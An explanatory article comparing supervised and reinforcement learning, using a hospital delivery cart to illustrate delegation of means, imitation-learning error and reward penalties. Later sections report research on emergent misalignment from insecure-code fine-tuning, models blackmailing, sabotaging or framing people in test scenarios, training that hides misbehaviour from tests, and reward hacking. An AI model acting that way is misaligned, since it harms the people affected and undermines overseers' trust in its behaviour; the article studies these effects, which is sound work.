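# Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and how far people direct the means a machine uses

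## What is the difference between telling a machine how to act and telling it what to achieve?

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two of the main methods of machine learning, the branch of computing in which a system learns its behaviour from data or experience instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, people give the system worked examples of the right output. In reinforcement learning, they give it a score, and it finds out by trial which behaviour scores well. People often match this pair with an older one from ordinary life, giving somebody a procedure to follow or naming a result and leaving the procedure to them.

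The match matters to anyone who has to answer for what a machine does, because choosing a result does not determine the actions the machine takes to reach it. Those actions are its means. Several means can usually lead to the same result, and they can differ in ways that people care about.

Suppose a hospital has a self-driving cart that can take any of three routes to carry samples from a ward to the laboratory. Porters used to make the trip on foot, and the hospital has a record of 100 of their trips.

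| Route | Time | Porters' trips, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 6 minutes | 89 |
| Public lobby | 4 minutes | 10 |
| Fire door | 3 minutes | 1 |

All three routes end at the same laboratory, but the lobby has visitors in it, and a hospital has good reasons to keep a fire door shut.

### Examples and scores

Whichever method the hospital uses, training produces a policy, which determines how the system behaves by giving the probability of each action in each situation. For the cart, the situation is a load of samples waiting at the ward and the actions are the three routes, so the policy is three probabilities. A real robot meets far more situations than anyone could list, and its policy has to cover ones that never came up in training. Policies are usually trained networks, though some are simple lookup tables and others involve a long search at the moment of action.

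Supervised learning trains a system on examples that each pair a situation with the output the system should give, called the label. The aim is for the system to extend the pattern to situations that the examples do not contain. Often the label is a category, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, and the question of means hardly arises. When the label is an action, it specifies the correct thing to do in that situation. If the actions come from a demonstrator, the method is called imitation learning. The porters' record could serve as a training set for it, with the route as the label on each trip. Calling the labels correct assumes that whoever supplied them knew what to do, which may not be true of the porters' record, since one of its hundred labels is the fire door.

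In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the system using a score, called the reward, for how well those actions worked. The learner has to discover which actions bring the most reward by trying them, because nobody tells it which are right. This is hard because an action can change the situation that comes next, and with it every later reward. A hospital using this approach might reward the cart for each delivery, with more for a quicker one, and could do without the porters' record.

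Trial and error also brings a problem that pure supervised learning does not have. To score well, the learner has to repeat what has worked, but to find anything better it has to try something new. A cart that learns this way will at some point go through the fire door to find out how that affects its score, unless somebody blocks the door or rules that route out.

In supervised learning, people supply the porters' record, which contains routes but doesn't state what the trips were for, whereas in reinforcement learning they supply a reward that measures success without specifying a route. This difference is why the two methods are compared to procedures and results, though how much each one fixes in practice depends on its mathematics.

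### Closed and open delegation

In the 1990s, Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, of Italy's National Research Council, developed a theory of the difference between handing over a procedure and handing over a result. The theory came from outside machine learning and was developed for software agents that act on somebody's behalf. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still treats their work as the native theory of delegation in research on multi-agent systems, in which several such agents work together.

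Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) starts with a simple case of delegation, in which a client, A, needs an action by a contractor, B, and includes that action in A's own plan. The delegation may exist only in A's mind, without B's agreement, so B does not need a mind and can be a cart as well as a porter.

What A hands over is a task, which they write as a pair:

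τ = (α, g)

Here α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action brings about. The two are paired because anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly one the client knows nothing about. A nurse who sends the cart "down the corridor to the laboratory" is also delegating the arrival of the samples. If the nurse sends it "to the laboratory", the nurse is also delegating some route, possibly one that nobody on the ward had in mind.

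Delegations differ in how much of the action and its intended result the client specifies. In closed delegation, the client fully specifies an action and expects the contractor only to carry it out. In open delegation, the client specifies very little, and may give only an abstract action or a result, leaving the contractor to work out the rest. An open request asks the contractor to "bring it about that" something is the case. Other requests fall between these extremes. For example, "Take these to the laboratory, but stay out of the lobby" rules out one route and lets the contractor choose between the other two.

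A request can also leave open when to act. "Take the tray when it needs to go" lets the contractor judge when that is, while "If the tray is full, take it to the laboratory" states the condition. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that even a stated condition can leave some discretion, because checking whether it holds may take planning.

Despite the risk of surprises, clients may delegate openly to save effort or because they lack the skill to plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi also stress that the client often cannot fill in the whole of α, because doing so takes local, up-to-date knowledge that only the contractor will have. A nurse on the ward, for example, cannot see that a bed is blocking the corridor two floors down. Open delegation also leaves the contractor to find a plan and sometimes to choose between rival plans. They accept that the better an agent is at solving problems for itself,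 the more likely its solution is to differ from what the client expected.

They also make a stronger claim, that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions as it carries them out. A cart with strict orders to use the corridor still adjusts its speed and steers around a mop bucket. This seems right, and it means that nobody can settle an autonomous machine's every movement in advance. But some choices matter more than others. Most hospitals would mind about the fire door, while few would mind how the cart gets past a bucket. A sensible client would want to know which choices remain open and what could go wrong with each, and a label of "open" or "closed" doesn't give them that information.

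Falcone and Castelfranchi define closed and open delegation by what each party believes about the task, so a client may think an order is closed while the contractor treats it as open. The contractor may then achieve the result but change the plan, which they call critical help. For example, if the nurse tells the cart to use the corridor and a bed blocks it, a cart that goes through the lobby instead achieves g but departs from α. Falcone and Castelfranchi think clients usually welcome this sort of initiative, but they also describe cases where it causes trouble, such as when the change interferes with somebody else's part of a larger plan or the contractor has no standing to make it.

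One way to handle such cases is to settle beforehand which departures are acceptable. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps. The envelope is a set of permitted actions:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of the agent's available actions, and ∧ means "and". The other four letters stand for semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions, all of which an action must meet. The agent may act without asking inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must abstain or refer the matter to somebody else outside it. A hospital might place the corridor inside, the lobby at the boundary and the fire door outside.

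Often nobody can be certain that an action meets the conditions, so a probabilistic version allows the agent to act only if the probability that all four hold reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls as the action becomes more serious, so the same degree of doubt might be acceptable for a detour through an empty lobby but not for the fire door. This lets people limit the means without choosing them for each trip.

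### Executive autonomy

A machine with executive autonomy can choose its means but not its goals. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished this from motivational autonomy, which he later explained as having goals of one's own. In a commentary in Duch, Tan and Franklin's collection *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), he described a system with executive autonomy alone as one that executes orders, with some freedom only over the timing and the means. A US military roadmap, which Omicini quotes in *On Autonomy*, defines an autonomous system in much the same way, as one that chooses its behaviour to pursue a goal that people have set.

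The term "executive autonomy" can mislead because Falcone and Castelfranchi have not always used it in the same way. In their 1999 paper, it is the lowest grade of freedom, in which the agent may decide only how to execute a plan that the client has completely specified. Freedom to choose the plan is a separate grade, "planning autonomy". *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) links "execution autonomy" to how open a delegation is, and openness gives an agent room to choose its means. In this broader sense, anyone who delegates a result and leaves the means open grants executive autonomy over the means.

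Autonomy of any kind is also relative. In the lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), Castelfranchi said that an agent is autonomous from somebody, in some context, with respect to some goal or action. Asking whether the hospital cart is autonomous is therefore not much use without specifying from whom and in what respect. The cart may be autonomous from the nurse in choosing its route but depend entirely on the nurse for its destination. It may also depend on the hospital's engineers for both, since they can retrain it.

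Restricting a machine to other people's goals gives less protection than one might think, because the machine can still pursue those goals by objectionable means. A cart that went through the fire door every night to get samples to the laboratory would be pursuing the hospital's own goal.

### Training, instruction and oversight

Falcone and Castelfranchi wrote mainly about requests from one agent to another. A request is only one of the points at which people can direct a machine that learns.

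During training, the earliest stage, people shape the policy for all the cart's trips by choosing the examples or the reward. Their influence is indirect, because an algorithm uses what they supply to produce the policy the cart follows.

People can also specify the means when they use the machine, if its design allows it. The nurse who loads the cart can enter "laboratory", which is an open task, or "laboratory, by the corridor", which is a closed one, and the same trained machine can receive both. If the cart has only a "go" button, the nurse cannot specify the route.

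Human oversight happens while the system is in use, when people watch it, approve its actions, correct it or stop it. A porter with a camera feed and a stop button could halt the cart in front of the fire door without knowing how it was trained or what the nurse entered.

Oversight and the closing of a task both restrict what a machine does, but Falcone and Castelfranchi treat them separately. Once a client has delegated an action, somebody may still need to check whether it succeeded. They list four arrangements: the client checks, the contractor checks, a third party checks, or nobody does. Any of these can go with an open task or a closed one. A ward could dictate every turn the cart takes and never find out whether the samples arrived, or let the cart choose its route and confirm every delivery. Such checking is narrower than oversight, because a person can establish whether something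 worked without having any power to intervene.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists autonomy and monitoring as separate aspects of a delegated task. A request may grant full autonomy in pursuing sub-tasks or be much more prescriptive, and monitoring may be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) argue that automation makes human intervention unnecessary, but that a system could in principle operate entirely without help and still be under meaningful human control.

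That argument is about concepts and does not guarantee that the control will work well. The porter's stop button is little use if the cart reaches the fire door before the porter looks at the screen.

The way a machine is trained need not match the way it is later told to do a task. Supervised learning is usually paired with closed delegation and reinforcement learning with open delegation. The pairing has some basis, since a label on an action supplies α and a reward for a delivery supplies a measure of g, but Falcone and Castelfranchi devised their terms for requests, not training. A hospital could train its cart by reward and then order it to use the corridor. It could also train the cart on the porters' record and give it an order that names only the laboratory. In that case the nurse has left the route open, and the cart's choice depends on what it learned from 89 trips by the corridor,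 10 through the lobby and one through the fire door.

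## How does supervised learning tell a system how to act, and where does that direction stop?

An algorithm that trains a cart on the porters' record has to turn 100 past trips into a probability for each route. Those probabilities depend on how the engineers choose to measure error, and that choice can determine whether the cart ever uses the fire door.

### Minimising the average loss

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, set out the standard procedure. The training data are N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each made up of an input x and its label y. The designer picks a family of candidate rules. Each candidate, h, gives an output h(x) for every input, and a loss function L(y, h(x)) measures how far that output is from y. For categories, the usual loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For quantities, it is the square of the difference. The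 algorithm searches the family for the rule with the smallest average loss on the examples:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

This average stands in for the expected loss on new inputs from the same source, which the designer wants to keep small. Common inputs therefore count for more than rare ones. A rule can match every example and still do badly on new inputs, especially if the examples are few or contain mistakes. Designers guard against this problem, called overfitting, by penalising complicated rules.

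Labels provide instructive feedback, which gives the right action whatever the learner did. If the porter took the corridor on some trip, the correction is "corridor" whether the half-trained cart chose the lobby or the fire door. A cart can therefore learn from the porters' record without leaving its charging bay. A reward is evaluative feedback, which scores only the action the learner took.

Since the cart's policy gives probabilities, a natural choice is the logarithmic loss. For each trip, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the porter's route. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the corridor, the lobby and the fire door, the average loss over the record is

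−(0.89 ln p₁ + 0.10 ln p₂ + 0.01 ln p₃)

The three probabilities must add up to 1, and the average loss is smallest, at about 0.38, when they equal the porters' frequencies of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. A policy that used the corridor 98% of the time and each of the other routes 1% of the time would have a loss of about 0.52. One that never used the fire door would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to something a porter did. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that minimising this loss means finding the policy that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text in the same way.

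The best-fitting cart takes 0.89 × 6 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.01 × 3 = 5.77 minutes on an average trip, the same as the porters. The loss does not measure time, so training does not favor faster routes. The cart also copies the porter's lapse, so the chance that it uses the fire door at least once in 100 trips is about 63%.

With the 0-or-1 loss, the best policy would be to take the corridor every time, which disagrees with the porters on 11 trips out of 100. The same record can therefore produce a cart that sometimes uses the fire door or one that never does, although nobody gave either cart an instruction about fire doors.

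### Labels for perception and labels for action

Labels direct a machine's means only if they are about actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) paired images from a racing game with a human player's joystick positions in one experiment, and images of handwritten characters with the letters they showed in another. The learning procedure is much the same in both, but a joystick position specifies an action, while a letter identifies what the image shows and leaves open what anyone does with it.

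A hospital might train its cart's camera system on thousands of photographs with labels such as "bed", "bucket" and "visitor". Even if the system recognised every object perfectly, something else would have to determine whether the cart waits, goes round or turns back. That could be a set of written rules, a program that searches for the quickest route, or a policy trained by reward. Someone who knows only that a machine uses supervised learning therefore knows little about who chose its means. Descriptions of real systems often miss this point.

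Perception labels can still indirectly affect the means a machine uses. A cart that mistakes a visitor for a bucket may pass too close. Correcting that error would help the cart recognize visitors but would not specify how it should treat them.

### What the examples leave out

Barto and Dietterich point out that supervised learning suits tasks that people do easily but can't explain how they do, such as reading handwriting or steering a car. The examples replace a specification that nobody can write, so there is no written rule to compare with the one the machine has learned.

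Suppose the porters used the lobby only when a bed was blocking the corridor. If the record doesn't mention beds, the best-fitting policy still sends the cart through the lobby on a tenth of its trips, but at random. When a bed is in the way, the cart will usually still head down the corridor.

Adding a column for beds would help, but it might not be enough. If all ten blockages fell on Tuesdays, "use the lobby when a bed is in the way" and "use the lobby on Tuesdays" would fit the record equally well. The rule the cart learns would depend on the family of rules and on how the algorithm selects among them, for example by favoring simpler ones. The porters' reason would have no effect unless it appeared in the data.

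### Small errors on long tasks

Choosing a route is one decision, but steering along it takes hundreds, and each affects what the cart's camera shows next. A cart that steers itself therefore violates the usual assumption in supervised learning theory that inputs come from a fixed source, whatever the learner does.

Porters keep to the middle of the corridor, so recordings of their steering would contain few examples of what to do with a wheel against the wall. If the cart drifts there, its situation is unlike its training examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further off course. Researchers call this compounding error. Behaviour cloning is their term for plain supervised learning from a demonstrator's actions.

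Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad the problem can get, and Ross and colleagues restate their result. Suppose a policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. The task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

The square appears because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and in the worst case that mistake spoils every step after it. For an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra loss of up to 0.01 × 100², or 100. That is the most that 100 steps can lose in total, so the bound does not rule out failure at every step. A bound that grew as εT would limit the extra loss to 1.

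The expected number of mistakes can be lower than the bound. Ross and colleagues cite a problem by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence from its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes has an exact formula. With the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, far fewer than the bound of 100 but still many more than 1.

### Asking the demonstrator again

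Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy in the usual way on the demonstrator's examples. The policy then runs for a while, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these examples to the original ones, trains again on the whole set, and repeats the process. A porter helping to train the cart this way would have to say how to steer when it is heading for a wall, even though no porter would have steered it there.

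For DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small. If u = 1 and ε = 0.01, uTε is 1 for a trip of 100 steps. But if the cart can fall down a stairwell, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the trip, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

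The comparison between 100 and 1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means something different in each bound. In the bound for behaviour cloning, it is the error rate in situations the demonstrator meets, while in DAgger's bound it is the error rate in situations the learner's own policies reach during training, where 0.01 may be harder to achieve. DAgger's guarantee also requires a demonstrator who can keep answering, a suitable loss function and enough rounds of training, and it is only that at least one of the policies produced during training will be good.

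Ross and colleagues' experiments show the problem. In their racing game, the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Adding more laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 examples a round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

They also trained a policy to copy the moves of a near-perfect planning program in Super Mario Bros. The policy often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from some distance away, so it had never provided an example of what to do right next to an obstacle.

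DAgger made less difference in handwriting recognition, where it got 85.5% of characters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary supervised training. The learner's guess at one letter was part of the input for the next, but a wrong guess didn't change the image of the next letter. Mistakes usually have less chance to compound in a perception system than in a system that steers.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding error. DAgger extends people's direction to situations they had not thought to demonstrate, but it takes a lot of their time, and somebody has to let an unreliable machine run to find those situations.

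### What later theory changed

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning need not be as bad as the T² bound suggests. They assumed that training uses the logarithmic loss, that one policy serves for every step, and that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the performance gap between the clone and the demonstrator grows only in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger in favourable cases. If the total reward for the task has a fixed maximum, the gap does not depend on the task's length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they found that longer tasks did not make the clone worse.

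The porters, however, vary their routes, and Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators' choices vary, growth with the square of the length can still be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

The assumption about the family of candidates also often fails in practice. A porter can hear a trolley coming round a corner, but a cart with only a camera cannot, so no policy available to the cart matches the porter's. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors can then grow with length even under the logarithmic loss, and that the usual kind of training objective, which adds up a separate loss for each step, cannot remove this growth. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found strong growth with length for behaviour cloning and weaker growth for DAgger. It compares these results with those of Foster and colleagues and suggests that a mismatch between the demonstrator and the candidate policies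 may be a more basic cause of this growth than too few examples.

A steering angle is continuous, so a learner can hardly ever match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances. This holds for any method that learns only from the demonstrator's data and produces a smooth policy with at most simple randomness. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the error doubles with each step.

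Robots trained by imitation do work, so engineers must be avoiding the worst case. Analysis and simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that some common practices help, such as having the policy commit to several actions at a time. Varied demonstrations also help, which for the cart would mean recording some trips that wander towards the walls and come back.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

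Research on language models also tests how far examples direct behaviour. Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on these pairs, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure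 is probably the better guide.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code framed as educational. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) both report that neither had the same effect. The educational version is the more informative comparison because its answers were also insecure, but given an innocent purpose for them, the model did not become malicious elsewhere. The labels determined what kind of code the model learned to write, but not what else it learned from the training.

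Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 other models, both of them very large. They asked models to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. On average, affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider change appeared, so stopping training early often prevented it.

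Later work has also made the change easier to explain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on questions that the original model represented as more similar to the training data. The same content also did more harm when presented as advice than as code. Wang and colleagues reversed the change with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such recoveries, because a similarly rapid one in its experiments depended largely on response length.

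Wang and colleagues produced the same kind of change with reinforcement learning by rewarding wrong answers, so the problem also occurs outside supervised learning. Still, the problem counts against the idea that people can specify how a machine will act by providing examples of every action they want.

### Putting the reasons in the examples

When examples of actions don't convey the reasons for them, developers can write the reasons into the examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They tested models in fictional situations where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time.

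Researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved properly in situations much like the test. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts, the model again behaved properly but also tended to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

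Another set of examples was much less like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice in line with Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | – | 22% |
| Right actions in situations like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
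| Right actions with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same method with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of conduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Released models showed a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included situations like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

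It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's document, the rate was 19%, so the subject matter alone did little. But the rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and their tests cover only a limited set of situations.

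The model learned from the reasons in the same way, by imitating text under the same kind of loss function. The audits matter because a model could learn to write good explanations without acting on them.

In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models before fine-tuning on documents discussing how they were meant to behave. Two models that then had identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on, so checking only the fine-tuning examples would not have revealed the difference.

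## What does reinforcement learning leave the system to decide?

Suppose the hospital sets the porters' record aside and rewards the cart with minus the number of minutes each delivery takes. The cart now gets one number per trip: −6 for the corridor, −4 for the lobby or −3 for the fire door. This is evaluative feedback. A cart that has only used the lobby has learned that the lobby scores −4, but not whether another route would score better.

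Scores are most useful when people can judge an attempt but can't supply the right answer. Barto and Dietterich mention master-level chess and the control of a national power grid. They compare the learner to somebody walking around with a mobile phone to find a stronger signal. No single reading shows where to go, so the person has to keep moving and comparing. For the same reason, the learner has to try some worse options. Choosing the better of two routes requires information about both, unlike finding a name in a telephone directory, which people can recognise on sight.

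### Exploration

In one simple method, the cart keeps an average score for each route and takes the route with the highest average. Suppose the engineers start all three averages at −5, and the cart happens to try the lobby first. The lobby's average rises to −4 and the others stay at −5, so the cart uses the lobby forever.

A common remedy is to have the cart choose its route at random on a small share of trips. If that share is 10% and each route is equally likely, the cart will take the fire door about once in 30 trips. The first time it does, it scores −3, and from then on it uses the fire door on about 93% of trips. It still takes the other two routes occasionally, so it can detect whether they have improved.

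### One update, step by step

Many systems, including most language models trained by reward, instead adjust the probability of each action directly. Suppose the cart starts with the porters' frequencies, 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, as its probabilities. The policy stores these as a preference, H, for each route. The probability of a route, π, is e^H for that route divided by the sum of e^H over all three. After a trip on route a with reward R, the algorithm makes two changes:

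H(a) ← H(a) + α(R − R̄)(1 − π(a))

H(b) ← H(b) − α(R − R̄)π(b), for every other route b

R̄ is the average reward so far, and α sets the size of the step. The route becomes more likely if its score is above the average and less likely if it is below.

The cart has been averaging −5.77, like the porters, when it takes the fire door and scores −3, which is 2.77 above average. If α is 0.1, the fire door's preference rises by 0.1 × 2.77 × 0.99, or about 0.27. The corridor's preference falls by about 0.25 and the lobby's by about 0.03. This one trip raises the probability of the fire door from 1% to 1.6% and lowers the corridor's from 89% to 86.3%. The lobby's probability rises from 10% to 12.1%, because its preference fell by less than the corridor's.

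A corridor trip scores slightly below average, so it makes the cart slightly less likely to take the corridor again. As the cart shifts to quicker routes, its average improves, until even the lobby's −4 is below average. If this continues for long enough, with small adjustments, the cart ends up using the fire door on nearly every trip.

The starting policy affects which routes the system can learn to take. A cart whose starting policy was always to take the corridor would never try the fire door, so no update could make it more likely to use that door.

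### Total reward and credit

When a task has many steps, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. From any moment, the total still to come is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that the designers choose. If it is 0, only the next reward counts, and as it approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

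Maximising a total makes it hard to tell which actions helped, a problem called credit assignment. Steering down the corridor takes hundreds of actions, but the cart may get only one score, at the end. The simplest algorithms treat every action on a quick trip as good and rely on many trips to average out the errors. Others also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from each situation. If the expected time to the laboratory jumps from two minutes to five just after a left turn, the turn was probably a mistake, and the algorithm can use that information before the trip ends.

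The cart usually learns from experience which situations are promising, rather than getting these estimates from people. Its training therefore determines intermediate aims as well as actions.

### What, not how

According to the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which Barto co-wrote, designers should use the reward to communicate what they want the machine to achieve, not how they want it achieved. For example, they should reward a chess program for winning, not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Designers who know something useful about how to do the task can put it into the starting policy instead.

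Yet in the same book, a robot arm incurs a small penalty for jerky movement, and the book suggests a negative reward for a can-collecting robot when it bumps into things. These penalties seem to concern the means, but they can be consistent with the rule because smooth movement can be part of what the designer wants, just as a hospital may want its samples delivered and its fire door shut. The rule is good advice against rewarding steps that matter only because they usually lead to something else, but a hospital can't use it to decide which features of a route matter for their own sake.

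The mathematics doesn't require designers to follow the rule either. Barto and Dietterich note that designers can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by using the loss to define the reward. The hospital could give the cart 1 point whenever it took the route a porter had taken, and 0 otherwise. The cart would still learn by trial and error, but the reward would specify the route. Reinforcement learning therefore lets the system choose the means only to the extent that the reward leaves them open.

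### Putting a price on the means

If the hospital rewards speed alone, the best policy always uses the fire door. The hospital can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The table gives each route's score as the hospital adds penalties.

| Route | Time only | Penalty of 4 on the fire door | Further penalty of 3 on the lobby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | −6 | −6 | −6 (best) |
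| Public lobby | −4 | −4 (best) | −7 |
| Fire door | −3 (best) | −7 | −7 |

With the penalty on the fire door, the cart goes through the lobby, among the visitors. To make it use the corridor, the hospital also has to penalise the lobby by more than 2 minutes, or at least 3 if it uses whole minutes.

The two penalties depend on each other. A penalty of 2 on the fire door would have been enough at first to make the lobby the best route. But the fire door would then score −5, so the cart would go back to it once the hospital penalised the lobby too. Correcting one unwanted route can bring back another that the hospital thought it had fixed.

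The best policy will also incur a penalty if doing so saves enough time. Suppose the cart can detect a bed that would delay it in the corridor by two minutes. The corridor now scores −8, so the best policy goes through the lobby or the fire door, which score −7 each. If a hospital thinks no time saving justifies opening the fire door, it needs to set a penalty larger than any possible delay.

None of this covers a route nobody has thought of. If a route through the operating department takes two minutes, it scores −2 and beats all the others. The hospital has to foresee every unwanted means and penalise it correctly, or the cart may earn a high reward in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A cart that copies the porters is unlikely to take an unusual route, because their record probably doesn't include it. But a cart that learns by reward will take the route if it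 is quick and the cart happens to find it.

### What people still fix

The hospital can avoid setting some of these reward values because its engineers also choose which actions are available. If the cart's list of routes contains only the corridor and the lobby, no reward can make it use the fire door. Excluding the door is easy when each action is a whole route. When each action is a turn of the wheels, almost any series of actions might end at the fire door, so the engineers need some other barrier, such as a program that stops the motors near the door.

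They also choose where the cart trains. If it practises at night, when the lobby is empty, its experience won't include the effects of driving through a crowd. A simulated building has the same problem if its designers leave out the visitors.

The starting policy affects which actions the cart is likely to try, as the corridor-only cart shows. Designers can also penalise a system for moving far from its starting policy.

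Finally, people set the time horizon, or how far ahead rewards count. Suppose opening the fire door sets off an alarm that delays the next trip by five minutes. If the total covers one trip at a time, the fire door is still best. If later trips count too, with a discount of γ per trip, the fire door counts as 3 + 5γ minutes and the lobby as 4, so the lobby is better whenever γ is above 0.2. But if the total covers only one day, the cart should still use the fire door on the last trip of the day, because the delay falls on the next morning.

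These choices can greatly limit the means the machine uses without specifying them. Different people make them at different times, so someone who reads only the reward function may have a poor idea of what the machine can do.

### Copying and winning at Go

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned the board game Go both by copying people's moves and from the results of games. The team first trained a network to predict the human player's next move, using 30 million positions from online games. The network was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

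The team then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for the moves along the way. Without looking ahead in the game, the trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

The full AlphaGo program combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. The network that copied people was better at suggesting moves to the search than the stronger network trained by reward. The team thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on the single best one. Reward training was more useful for judging positions, and the team trained a value network on games played by the reward-trained network. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol,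 one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move, now famous as move 37, that DeepMind estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. The search favours moves with a high value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result the search has estimated for the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is how often the search has already tried it. The bonus, U, starts very small for a move that people hardly ever play. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until he saw the move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." But people can find improbable moves too, and DeepMind gave the same 1-in-10,000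 estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the one he won.

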